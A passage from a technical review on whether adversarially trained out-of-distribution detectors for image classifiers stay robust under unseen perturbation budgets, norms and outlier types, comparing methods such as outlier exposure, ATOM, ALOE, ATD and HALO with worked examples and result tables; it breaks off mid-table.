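# Whether adversarially trained out-of-distribution detectors generalize to unseen perturbation budgets, norms and outlier types

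## What does an adversarially trained out-of-distribution detector learn to resist?

An image classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as horse and truck, will label a handwritten digit as one of the ten, sometimes with near-total confidence. Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the label. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In most of this literature, an OOD input shows a class absent from the training data. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this a semantic shift and distinguish it from covariate shifts, such as a change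 of style or a small malicious alteration, which do not change the image's meaning.

Barely visible changes to an image can often fool out-of-distribution detectors, as they can classifiers, making the detector accept an outlier or reject an in-distribution image. Since 2018 the main remedy has been adversarial training, in which the network trains on images that an attack has already altered. Each training run fixes the largest permitted change (the perturbation budget), the way of measuring it (the norm) and a set of outlier images. Attackers may use other budgets and norms, and real-world outliers may differ from those in training, so the value of the training depends on how far its effect extends beyond these choices.

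### Scores, thresholds and metrics

A detector computes an outlier score $s(x)$ for each input and flags it as OOD when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The simplest score uses the classifier's softmax output, a list of class probabilities that sum to one, and rises as the largest probability falls. Operators rarely know what OOD inputs will turn up, so they usually set the threshold using ID data alone, for instance so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

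That practice gives the first common metric, the false positive rate (FPR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. The other metric, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

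Suppose ten ID images score 0.1, nine score 0.3 and one scores 0.7, while five OOD images score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.85 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.3 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images, or 95%. It also accepts the OOD image that scores 0.2, so the FPR is one in five, or 20%. The OOD image has the higher score in 88 of the 100 possible ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Most later work on robust detection treats ID inputs as the positive class, so its FPR figures are not comparable with those in the 2018 paper. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

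### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues' paper also introduced the training method on which nearly everything here builds. Outlier exposure shows the classifier a set of training outliers alongside its ordinary data and penalises confident predictions on them. For a classifier $f$ with $K$ classes the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_\theta(x)_y\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(U, f_\theta(x'))\big].$$

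The first term is the usual classification loss on ID data. In the second, $H(U, f_\theta(x'))$ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution over the classes and the network's output on an outlier $x'$. This cross-entropy is smallest when the network gives every class probability $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images.

The method depends on transfer even without an attack, because the outliers in use differ from those in the detector's training set. On clean images, a detector can generalize well beyond its training outliers. For CIFAR-10, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small images from the web, and the test outliers came from other datasets. Average AUROC rose from 0.893 for the plain softmax score to 0.978. A classifier of house numbers, trained with natural photographs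 as outliers, could also detect emojis as outliers.

### Attacking the detector

A threat model specifies which inputs an attacker may change (ID, OOD or both), a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest size allowed. With pixel values scaled to 0–1, the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Most of the literature uses L-infinity with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which allows every pixel value in the image to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

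The standard way to search for a damaging change is projected gradient descent (PGD). Against an OOD image the attacker wants a low outlier score and repeats the step

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x s(x+\delta_t)\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to move each pixel value to raise the score. The attack takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the opposite direction, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then trims any change that exceeds the budget. For an ID image the minus becomes a plus, because the attacker wants the detector to reject it. PGD does not search the permitted set exhaustively, so the error it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, and a weak attack can make a detector look more robust than it is.

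An attack on the detector has to use the gradient of the detector's own score. This is called an end-to-end attack, and it differs from the more familiar attack on the classifier's label. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2022) compared the two on OSAD, a defence whose original evaluation had used label attacks. Under a label attack, OSAD's classification accuracy fell to 0.419 while its detection AUROC stayed at 0.813. Under an end-to-end attack, accuracy was 0.777 and AUROC dropped to 0.544, close to chance.

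All this assumes that a slightly altered ID image is still ID, and that a detector is wrong to reject it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) builds this assumption into its definition, under which a permitted perturbation preserves an image's meaning and therefore its status as ID. To support it, Chen, Li and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images by up to 1/255 to change their predicted labels, and found that various detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the results as OOD. For comparison, a detector set to accept 95% of clean ID images flags 5% of them. But the experiment only measures how detectors behave, so the assumption rests mostly on the definition. It seems hard to dispute at 8/255, since a person still sees the same object in the image.

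### Why attacking both sides is harder to withstand

In the worked example, suppose an attack can move any score by up to 0.35, within the limits of 0 and 1. If the attacker alters only the OOD images, their scores drop to 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.6. Three of the five now fall below the threshold of 0.3, and the OOD image has the higher score in only 58 of 100 pairs.

| Images attacked | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
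|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 20% |
| OOD only | 0.58 | 60% |
| ID only | 0.58 | 60% |
| Both | 0.20 | 100% |

The metric does not show how the attack on ID images would affect a deployed detector. The attack raises these images' scores to 0.45, 0.65 and 1, so the threshold must rise to 0.65 to still accept nineteen of them, and at that level it also accepts three OOD images. A deployed detector with its threshold fixed at 0.3 would accept no more OOD images than before, but it would reject all twenty ID images.

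When the attacker alters both ID and OOD images, each image still has the same budget, but the two scores in a pair move towards each other. If a perturbation can shift a score by at most $\Delta$, a gap just over $\Delta$ keeps the pair correctly ordered when one image is attacked, but the gap must exceed $2\Delta$ when both are. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe this as an effective doubling of the budget. They tested their own detector, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a budget of 8/255. Its AUROC was 0.943 on clean images, 0.837 with ID images attacked, 0.862 with OOD images attacked and 0.693 with both attacked. Attacking both lowered AUROC by 0.250, more than the two one-sided losses combined (0.187).

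A robust AUROC therefore means little unless we know which inputs the attack could perturb. Averaging over several conditions can make the score even harder to interpret. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results averaged over one clean condition and five attacked ones, which covers more kinds of attack than a single PGD figure but does not show which attacks lowered the score.

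### The collapse of plain outlier exposure

Outlier exposure on its own gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) used it to train a network on CIFAR-10, then tested the network on six OOD datasets not used in training. On clean images, the FPR at 95% TPR was 3.66% and the AUROC was 0.988. After 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 on the OOD images only, the FPR rose to 99.94% and the AUROC fell to 0.003. Random guessing would have scored 95% and 0.5. An AUROC so close to zero means that the attack reversed the ranking, with the detector scoring nearly every altered OOD image as more in-distribution than nearly every genuine CIFAR-10 image.

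A small budget also causes the collapse. In their other paper that year, the same group allowed changes of only 1/255 to both ID and OOD images, with ten PGD steps, and the FPR of outlier exposure rose from 4.47% to 99.99%.

Newer detectors without adversarial training are also vulnerable. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked a range of scores computed from ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. When OOD images were perturbed to look ID to the detector, the plain softmax score had an AUROC of 0.578 at a budget of 2/255, 0.251 at 4/255 and 0.038 at 8/255. None of the existing scores they compared, including recent ones, kept an AUROC above 0.2 at 8/255. A detector's performance on clean outliers is evidently a poor predictor of its performance on attacked ones.

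### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training replaces each outlier in the objective with the worst version of it that the threat model allows:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_\theta(x)_y\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \ell_{\text{out}}\big(f_\theta(x'+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for treating an outlier as ID, and $p$ specifies the norm. At each step, PGD searches for the perturbation that makes the current network most confident on each outlier, and training then updates the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images. For the next batch, PGD attacks the updated network. Training this way is slow. In the ATOM experiments, plain outlier exposure took about 5 hours to train, and the adversarial versions took 17 to 24 hours.

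The idea goes back to adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), proposed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). The paper proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, become arbitrarily confident as an input moves to infinity in almost any direction. The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because their pixel values are bounded, but it gave a reason to control confidence far from the data directly. Training for low confidence on noise images was not enough, because the network was still highly confident at points close to those images. ACET therefore penalised the highest confidence anywhere within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 from each noise image. That budget is almost ten times 8/255, and it was reasonable only because a noise image altered by that much is still noise.

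Later methods mostly replaced the noise with natural images. They differ in the target output for outliers and in which images the training attack alters. ACET and ALOE (the method in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*) push the network towards uniform class probabilities on outliers. ATOM instead gives the network an extra output, class $K+1$, for outliers; the penalty is $-\log f_\theta(x'+\delta)_{K+1}$, and the probability of that class is the outlier score. ALOE applies a worst-case maximum to the ID classification loss as well as the outlier loss. The ALOE paper also tests a variant called AOE, which attacks the ID images but leaves the outliers clean.

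| Method | ID images in training | Training outliers | Target for outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | clean | clean | uniform |
| ACET | clean | attacked | uniform |
| ATOM | clean | half attacked, half clean | class $K+1$ |
| AOE | attacked | clean | uniform |
| ALOE | attacked | attacked | uniform |

Adversarial training makes a detector more resistant to the attack used in training. In the test where plain outlier exposure had an FPR of 99.94%, ACET, retrained on natural outliers at 8/255, had an FPR of 74.45%, and ATOM had one of 20.55%. Part of ATOM's lead comes from a careful choice of training outliers.

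The choice of which images to attack during training also matters. Chen and colleagues compared three detectors on CIFAR-10, attacking both ID and OOD images at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual size. Adversarial training on ID images alone, without any outliers, gave an AUROC of 0.667, while AOE reached 0.784 and ALOE 0.913. But ALOE still accepted 54% of attacked OOD images at 95% TPR, and 92% when CIFAR-100 was the ID data.

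*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) shows the mechanism more clearly in a small experiment. The experiment placed two ID classes and two patches of outliers as squares on a plane, spaced so that a perfectly robust detector was possible, and trained the same small network in four ways. Trained without attacks, the network separated the clean data perfectly, but small perturbations could move points across the boundary. Training with attacks on ID points only made the area around the ID squares robust, but the network still accepted some points near the outliers as ID. Training with attacks on outliers only had the opposite effect. Only the network trained against both kinds of attack classified every permitted perturbation correctly. A two-dimensional experiment proves nothing about photographs, but it does show that one-sided training can fail to produce a fully robust boundary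 even when the network is able to represent one.

HALO uses a somewhat different objective, which computes only part of the loss on the perturbed image. One term penalises wrong outputs on the clean image, and another penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images. The user can adjust the weight on the second term to trade clean performance against robustness.

### What can change between training and test

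In each of these objectives, the outlier term constrains the network only at points within $\varepsilon$ of some training outlier. A photograph from a new dataset will almost never lie that close to one, because two unrelated images differ by far more than 8/255 in most of their pixels. The objective therefore guarantees nothing about attacked test images. Any robustness on them comes from how the network generalises, which may differ depending on whether the perturbation budget, the norm or the outlier type has changed.

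A detector may face a different perturbation budget from the one it was trained on. Robustness at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 covers smaller budgets, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Robustness at a smaller budget does not guarantee robustness at a larger one, and published training budgets range from 1/255 for ALOE to 0.3 for ACET.

An attacker may also perturb in-distribution (ID) images. ACET and ATOM are not trained on attacked ID images, so any resistance they show to such attacks is a by-product of their other training.

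Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that ALOE and another method, RATIO, minimise the same function but with different perturbations, L-infinity for ALOE and L2 for RATIO. The two norms permit quite different changes to an image. An L2 budget of 0.5 could go entirely into one pixel value, moving it about sixteen times as far as an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows, or it could be spread thinly over the whole image.

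Fog, blur and heavy compression change many pixels by too much to fit within a norm ball of reasonable size, but they can leave the object in an image recognisable. Chen and colleagues used such corruptions as an attack in their ATOM experiments. They made 75 versions of each OOD image, from 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and kept the one with the lowest outlier score. This attack needs only the detector's outputs, not its gradients. They also ran PGD on the corrupted image, which added a gradient-based perturbation to the corruption.

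Finally, the test outliers may come from a different source than the training outliers. Researchers commonly sort test OOD data by their distance from the ID data. Near-OOD data resemble the ID data but differ in meaning, as CIFAR-100 does for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Far-OOD data, such as house numbers or textures, also look different. Far-OOD inputs are usually easier to detect when clean, but that doesn't establish that they are easier to detect under attack.

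Nearly all the published figures include this last change, because almost every evaluation takes its OOD images from datasets that the detector did not train on. ATOM's 20.55%, for example, was measured on unseen outliers with the training budget and norm. Measuring the effect of a larger budget or a new norm therefore requires comparing the detector's result with its result on the same test datasets under the attack it trained for, not with its clean score.

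## Does robustness survive a larger perturbation, or an attack on ordinary inputs?

Adversarial training moves the detector's boundary away from the attacked images by roughly the attack's perturbation budget. Whether the detector also withstands a larger attack depends on how far apart the ID images and outliers are, and on where the boundary lies between them.

### A margin the size of the budget

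Suppose each image is a point on a line, with distance measured in units of 1/255, so an attack with a budget of 4/255 can move a point by up to 4. ID images are at 0 and outliers are at 12. The detector flags any point to the right of a boundary $t$ as an outlier. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ fails on an outlier if $12-\varepsilon > t$ and on an ID image if $\varepsilon \le t$.

Training at 1/255 with attacks on both sides allows any boundary from 1 to 11. A boundary at 6 would also withstand a 4/255 attack, but one at 10 would not, because the attack moves the outlier to 8, where the detector accepts it. Training at 4/255 narrows the range to boundaries from 4 to 8, all of which withstand attacks of 1/255 and 4/255 but fail at 8/255.

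Training cannot make both ID images and outliers withstand 8/255 here, because the boundary would have to be at least 8 and also below 4. If the training attacks only outliers, any boundary that is at least 0 and below 4 works. The outliers then withstand 8/255, but the ID images may not withstand any perturbation.

| Training attack | Boundaries that pass | Guaranteed for outliers | Guaranteed for ID images |
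|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255, both sides | 1 to 11 | 1/255 | 1/255 |
| 4/255, both sides | 4 to 8 | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| 8/255, outliers only | 0 to 4 | 8/255 | none |
| 8/255, both sides | none | – | – |

The same reasoning works for a linear score on a whole image, $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$. The worst L-infinity attack shifts every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. An outlier therefore stays above the threshold $\tau$ as long as

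$$\varepsilon < \frac{s(x)-\tau}{\lVert w\rVert_1}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If every weight has size 0.01, an attack lowers the score by about 0.12 at 1/255, 0.48 at 4/255 and 0.96 at 8/255. An outlier that scores 0.5 above the threshold withstands the first two attacks but not the third.

A linear score falls at a constant rate as the budget grows, but a neural network's score may drop steeply just beyond the training budget $\varepsilon$, because adversarial training flattens the score within $\varepsilon$ of the training images and not necessarily farther out.

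Some methods even encourage this. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), a method for classifiers, doubles the perturbation $\delta$ that the attack found and trains the network to give $x+2\delta$ the label that an ordinary, non-robust network gives $x+\delta$. Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain that this encourages stable outputs up to the training budget and less so beyond it. The purpose is to recover clean accuracy, which an unnecessarily wide margin reduces.

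HALO uses this helper term on ID images. The HALO paper also tested a similar term on the training outliers, which worsened detection at the training budget of 8/255. AUROC fell from 0.802 to 0.764 when OOD images were attacked, and from 0.604 to 0.511 when both ID and OOD images were attacked. The classifier's accuracy under attack also fell, from 47.6% to 42.8%, so the comparison does not isolate the effect on detection. The paper's explanation is still plausible. Test OOD data differ from the training outliers, so reducing the margin around the training outliers may hurt generalization to new ones. If so, a detector needs some extra margin on its training outliers to stay robust on unfamiliar ones, even at the budget it was trained for.

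### ALOE from 1/255 to 4/255

Chen and colleagues varied the budget in their ALOE experiments, attacking ID and OOD images together. The AUROCs for CIFAR-10 were:

| Detector | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.251 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Adversarial training on ID images, no outliers | 0.667 | 0.560 | 0.499 | 0.480 |
| AOE (ID images attacked, outliers clean) | 0.784 | 0.669 | 0.544 | 0.592 |
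| ALOE (both attacked) | 0.913 | 0.833 | 0.735 | 0.755 |

Chen and colleagues probably retrained their detectors for each budget, so their results probably don't test whether a detector trained at 1/255 withstands attacks up to four times as large. They do not say whether they retrained, but two details suggest that they did. Their rule for the number of PGD steps in training depends on the budget, giving two steps at 1/255 and five at 4/255. ALOE and AOE also both scored higher at 4/255 than at 3/255. A larger budget cannot make a fixed network more robust, since the attacker could still use every smaller perturbation, so the two sets of scores must come from different networks unless the attack searched badly. The detectors without adversarial training, whose training does not depend on the budget, all scored lower at 4/255 than at 3/255.

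If this reading is right, each adversarially trained detector in the table was tested against the attack it had trained for. ALOE still lost 0.158 of AUROC between 1/255 and 4/255, even though its training budget rose to match, which shows that the task becomes harder as the budget grows. It remains unknown how an ALOE detector trained at 1/255 would perform at 4/255. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small rise at the end may be noise.

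Plain outlier exposure trains on clean images, so every perturbation budget is new to it. On CIFAR-10 it collapsed at the smallest budget. It did much better on a dataset of German traffic signs, with an AUROC of 0.961 at 1/255, 0.831 at 2/255 and 0.669 at 4/255, probably because traffic signs look quite unlike the scenes and textures used as OOD data and so were easy to separate to begin with. But the AUROC overstates how well it held up, since the FPR at 95% TPR was already 25.9% at 1/255 and reached 96.8% at 2/255.

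### Detectors trained at 8/255

Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed the doubt about training budgets. They trained every defence in their comparison at 8/255, including ALOE and AOE, and attacked each one at 4/255 and 8/255. The training outliers were photographs of food, and the results are averages over eight other datasets. These are the AUROCs for CIFAR-10, using the plain softmax score for every detector except ATD, which has its own:

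| Detector | Clean | OOD, 4/255 | OOD, 8/255 | ID, 4/255 | ID, 8/255 | Both, 4/255 | Both, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.862 | 0.915 | 0.837 | 0.883 | 0.693 |
| HAT | 0.770 | 0.658 | 0.548 | 0.665 | 0.560 | 0.541 | 0.325 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.612 | 0.538 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.373 | 0.287 |
| AOE | 0.780 | 0.654 | 0.527 | 0.658 | 0.544 | 0.514 | 0.285 |

Neither attack exceeds the training budget, so the table shows how detectors decline within that budget but doesn't test transfer beyond it. Training at 8/255 also did not guarantee good results at that budget. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, every detector except ATD did worse than chance, even though ATD faced 100 attack steps and the others only ten. Other scores helped somewhat. HAT reached 0.415 with OpenMax, a score that adds an "unknown" class to the classifier's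 output.

ATD's AUROC falls faster as attacks approach the 8/255 budget. When only OOD images were attacked, it fell by 0.024 from 0 to 4/255 and by 0.057 from 4/255 to 8/255. When in-distribution images were attacked too, it fell by 0.060 and then 0.190. On CIFAR-100, attacking both reduced AUROC from 0.877 on clean images to 0.742 at 4/255 and 0.553 at 8/255. These results give no sign that the decline levels off beyond 8/255.

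The two-sided results allow a rough estimate of robustness at larger budgets, since attacking both images in a pair effectively doubles the budget. If the score were linear, a two-sided attack at $\varepsilon$ would give the same AUROC as a one-sided attack at $2\varepsilon$. In the table, this rule is close for HAT, which scores 0.541 under the two-sided attack at 4/255 and 0.548 and 0.560 under the one-sided attacks at 8/255. The rule is somewhat optimistic for ATD (0.883 against 0.862 and 0.837) and far too pessimistic for ALOE (0.373 against 0.538 and 0.664).

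Applied to ATD at 8/255, the rule predicts an AUROC of about 0.69 for a one-sided attack at 16/255. This is a guess and probably too high, because a one-sided attack at 16/255 leaves the region in which training flattened the score, while a two-sided attack at 8/255 stays within it. Results at 16/255 have been published for another detector, AROS, but how informative they are depends on the strength of the attack.

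Lyons Keenan and colleagues also compared detectors over a range of attack budgets, after training HALO and its competitors at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, HALO came first at every budget, whether the attack changed ID images, OOD images or both, except that ATOM was slightly better when the attack changed only OOD images and the budget was at most 1/255. ATOM has excellent clean scores, which evidently stay high under a very small attack. Rankings can therefore reverse between budgets, so a comparison at 1/255 is weak evidence about 8/255. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, HALO lost its lead when strong attacks changed both ID and OOD images.

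The robustness achievable at a given budget also depends heavily on the ID data. When both ID and OOD images were attacked at 8/255, HALO's AUROC was 0.943 for traffic signs against textures. Under the same attack, its average over several OOD datasets was 0.604 for CIFAR-10 and 0.301 for CIFAR-100. For TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained and tested at only 2/255, and HALO's AUROC was still between 0.33 and 0.44, worse than chance.

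The number of classes seems to explain little of the low score. When they trained HALO on just the first 25 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested it against CIFAR-10, the two-sided AUROC rose only from 0.241 to 0.307. They suspect the variety of the images matters more. In terms of the line above, the gap between ID images and outliers may be too narrow for a margin of 8/255 on each side.

### The second and third tests of ATOM

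ATOM might seem to be a clear case of robustness that failed under a larger attack, because later tests gave much lower figures than the original ones. Yet the budget never changed. Chen and colleagues trained ATOM at 8/255, using five PGD steps on outliers only, and tested it at 8/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues and Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked it at 8/255 too. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the AUROCs were:

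| Test | Clean | OOD attacked | ID attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 40 steps | 0.992 | 0.889 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues, 100 steps and 5 restarts | – | 0.838 | – | – |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 100 steps | 0.983 | 0.447 | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues, 40 steps | 0.967 | 0.646 | 0.095 | 0.005 |

(The last row averages the six OOD datasets that Lyons Keenan and colleagues report separately.)

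More attack steps explain only a small part of the gap between 0.889 and 0.447. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of steps to 100 and restarted the attack five times, AUROC fell by 0.051. The choice of test data could explain more. In their 40-step test, ATOM's AUROC under attack ranged from 0.684 on one dataset of scenes to 0.995 on another, so a different mix of datasets can change the average substantially.

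Training details also matter. When Chen and colleagues varied only the weight on the outlier loss, the average AUROC under attack ranged from 0.641 to 0.942. Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained ATOM with a different set of outliers, which may be why their figure differs from the other two.

The CIFAR-100 results vary even more. When OOD images were attacked, Chen and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.880, or 0.823 under the stronger attack, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found 0.728, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues found almost exactly zero. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues' ATOM network was already poor on clean images, with an average AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.931 for the original, so the training had probably gone wrong. The three tests show that ATOM's robustness at its own budget holds up in some set-ups but is fragile in others, and they provide no evidence about larger budgets.

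### From outliers to ordinary inputs, and back

Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate attacks on ordinary inputs with a self-driving car. A slight change to the car's view of a clear road could make the scene look anomalous, and the car would slow down or change its route for no reason.

ATOM does much worse when an attack changes ID inputs than when it changes outliers, and its robustness on outliers gives ID inputs almost no protection. In the test by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, attacking only ID images reduced its AUROC to 0.156 on CIFAR-10 and 0.089 on CIFAR-100, which means that ATOM usually rated a slightly altered ID image as more outlier-like than a real outlier. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found an average of 0.095 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.030 for outlier exposure without adversarial training.

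The example with the line shows why this can happen. If training perturbs only the outliers, it pushes the boundary towards the ID images, and no term in the loss keeps it at a distance from them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues saw this in a two-dimensional experiment. Attacking only the outliers drew the boundary tighter around the ID data wherever outliers were nearby, which slightly improved robustness for outliers and could reduce it for ID data. Attacking only the ID data widened the margin around them, but less on the side facing the outliers.

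From such toy experiments one would expect the failure to be symmetrical, with training on attacked ID images leaving outliers exposed. On photographs it is not. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested TRADES, an adversarial training method for classifiers that perturbs ID images and uses no outliers at all. They averaged three training runs on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
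|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (ID images only) | 0.719 | 0.576 | 0.608 | 0.463 |
| HALO (ID images and outliers) | 0.920 | 0.776 | 0.802 | 0.604 |

TRADES did slightly better against attacks on OOD images, which it had never trained for, than against attacks on ID images. HAT, which also trains without outliers, was about equally robust to both attacks at 8/255, scoring 0.548 on attacked OOD images and 0.560 on attacked ID images in the earlier table. Lyons Keenan and colleagues conclude from their toy model that the two kinds of robustness are not interchangeable. Their results on photographs support this for training on outliers alone, as in ATOM, but much less for training on ID images alone.

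A likely reason is that photographs of different things share many visual features. A classifier that must recognise a horse despite small perturbations has to rely on features that they cannot easily change, and it will use the same features on a picture of a building. In the two-dimensional experiments, by contrast, the ID squares and the outlier squares lie in separate parts of the plane, so the network can be smooth around one and steep around the other. Shared features don't explain why ATOM's training on outliers fails to help against attacks on ID images. ATOM may learn to recognise ID images from clean examples only, which would let it use fragile features. When an attack removes those features, ATOM would then tend to classify the image as an outlier.

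TRADES gives only modest protection in any case. Its AUROC on clean images is 0.719, far below HALO's 0.920, and an attack lowers it further. When only the OOD images are attacked, HALO loses slightly more AUROC than TRADES (0.118 against 0.111), but it starts from a much higher level. On this evidence, much of the benefit of adding outliers to adversarial training comes from better separation of clean images, which keeps AUROC higher after an attack.

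The benefit of also perturbing the outliers is less consistent. In the original ALOE experiments, ALOE's AUROC was 0.129 to 0.191 higher at every budget than that of AOE, which leaves the outliers clean. But when Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained both at 8/255 with food photographs as outliers, the two scored almost the same on attacked OOD images (0.538 for ALOE and 0.527 for AOE). ALOE did better on attacked ID images, with 0.664 against 0.544. Perturbing the outliers may have helped more in the original experiments because those outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much more varied dataset.

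Once training covers both ID images and outliers, the exact balance between them matters little within a reasonable range. HALO has separate weights for robustness on each. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared a version weighted towards ID images (3 and 2) with one weighted towards outliers (2 and 5). The first had an average AUROC of 0.780 with ID images attacked and 0.804 with OOD images attacked; the second had 0.776 and 0.807. These differences are in the expected direction but barely larger than the variation between training runs. At more extreme weights, performance fell noticeably, and raising the weight for either ID images or outliers stopped improving robustness even on the type being favoured.

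## Does robustness against one norm carry over to another?

A detector trained under one norm may be attacked with perturbations under another that its training didn't cover. Whether these are more harmful than the perturbations it was trained on depends on the geometry of the two norms and on how the detector's score responds to changes in each pixel.

### A cube and a ball in 3,072 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 pixel values, is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The perturbations that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows form a cube around that point. The centre of each face is 8/255, or 0.031, from the image. At a corner every pixel value has moved by the full 8/255, and the Euclidean distance is

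$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 55.4\times 0.0314\approx 1.74.$$

The largest L2 ball that fits inside the cube therefore has a radius of 0.031, and the smallest one that contains the cube has a radius of 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 lies between the two, so neither the cube nor the L2 ball of that radius contains the other. Spread evenly over the whole image, a change of that size moves each pixel value by only 2.3/255.

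Robustness to L2 perturbations guarantees more robustness to L-infinity perturbations than the reverse. A detector that withstands every L-infinity perturbation up to 8/255 around an image is guaranteed to withstand L2 perturbations only up to 0.031, which is negligible. A detector that withstands every L2 perturbation up to 1.0 is guaranteed to withstand L-infinity perturbations up to 4.6/255, more than half the usual budget. Beyond these limits, robustness in the new norm depends on the detector.

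### When the new norm is an easier test

An L-infinity attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers a linear score with weights $w$ by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, as before. The best L2 attack of size $r$ moves the image straight against $w$ and lowers the score by $r\lVert w\rVert_2$, where $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length of the weights. An L2 attack of 128/255, the budget that *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) used to test its detector AROS, is weaker than an L-infinity attack of 8/255 when

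$$\frac{128}{255}\lVert w\rVert_2 < \frac{8}{255}\lVert w\rVert_1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lVert w\rVert_1 > 16\,\lVert w\rVert_2 .$$

If $k$ weights have the same size and the rest are zero, the ratio $\lVert w\rVert_1/\lVert w\rVert_2$ is $\sqrt{k}$, which ranges from 1 for a single pixel value to 55.4 for all 3,072. With such weights, the L2 attack is weaker whenever the score depends on more than 256 pixel values, a twelfth of the image.

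An L1 attack changes the pixel values with the largest weights, so a budget of $r$ lowers the score by at most $r$ times the largest weight. The next table gives the drop in score as a multiple of the drop from an L-infinity attack of 8/255, again with $k$ equal weights.

| Pixel values that affect the score | L2 attack, 128/255 | L1 attack, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
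| 256 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 64 | 2.00 | 5.98 |

A good result under L2 may therefore mean only that the L2 attack was weaker. But the training norm also affects how concentrated the weights are. L-infinity training penalises $\lVert w\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, which for a given Euclidean length is smallest when most of the weight is on a few pixel values. L-infinity training may therefore leave a network more exposed to L1 and L2 attacks than we would expect if its gradient were evenly spread.

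Neural networks are not linear, but results for classifiers fit this picture fairly well. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against one norm each and attacked them in three. These are the shares of images still classified correctly:

| Norm used in training | L-infinity, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
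|---|---|---|---|
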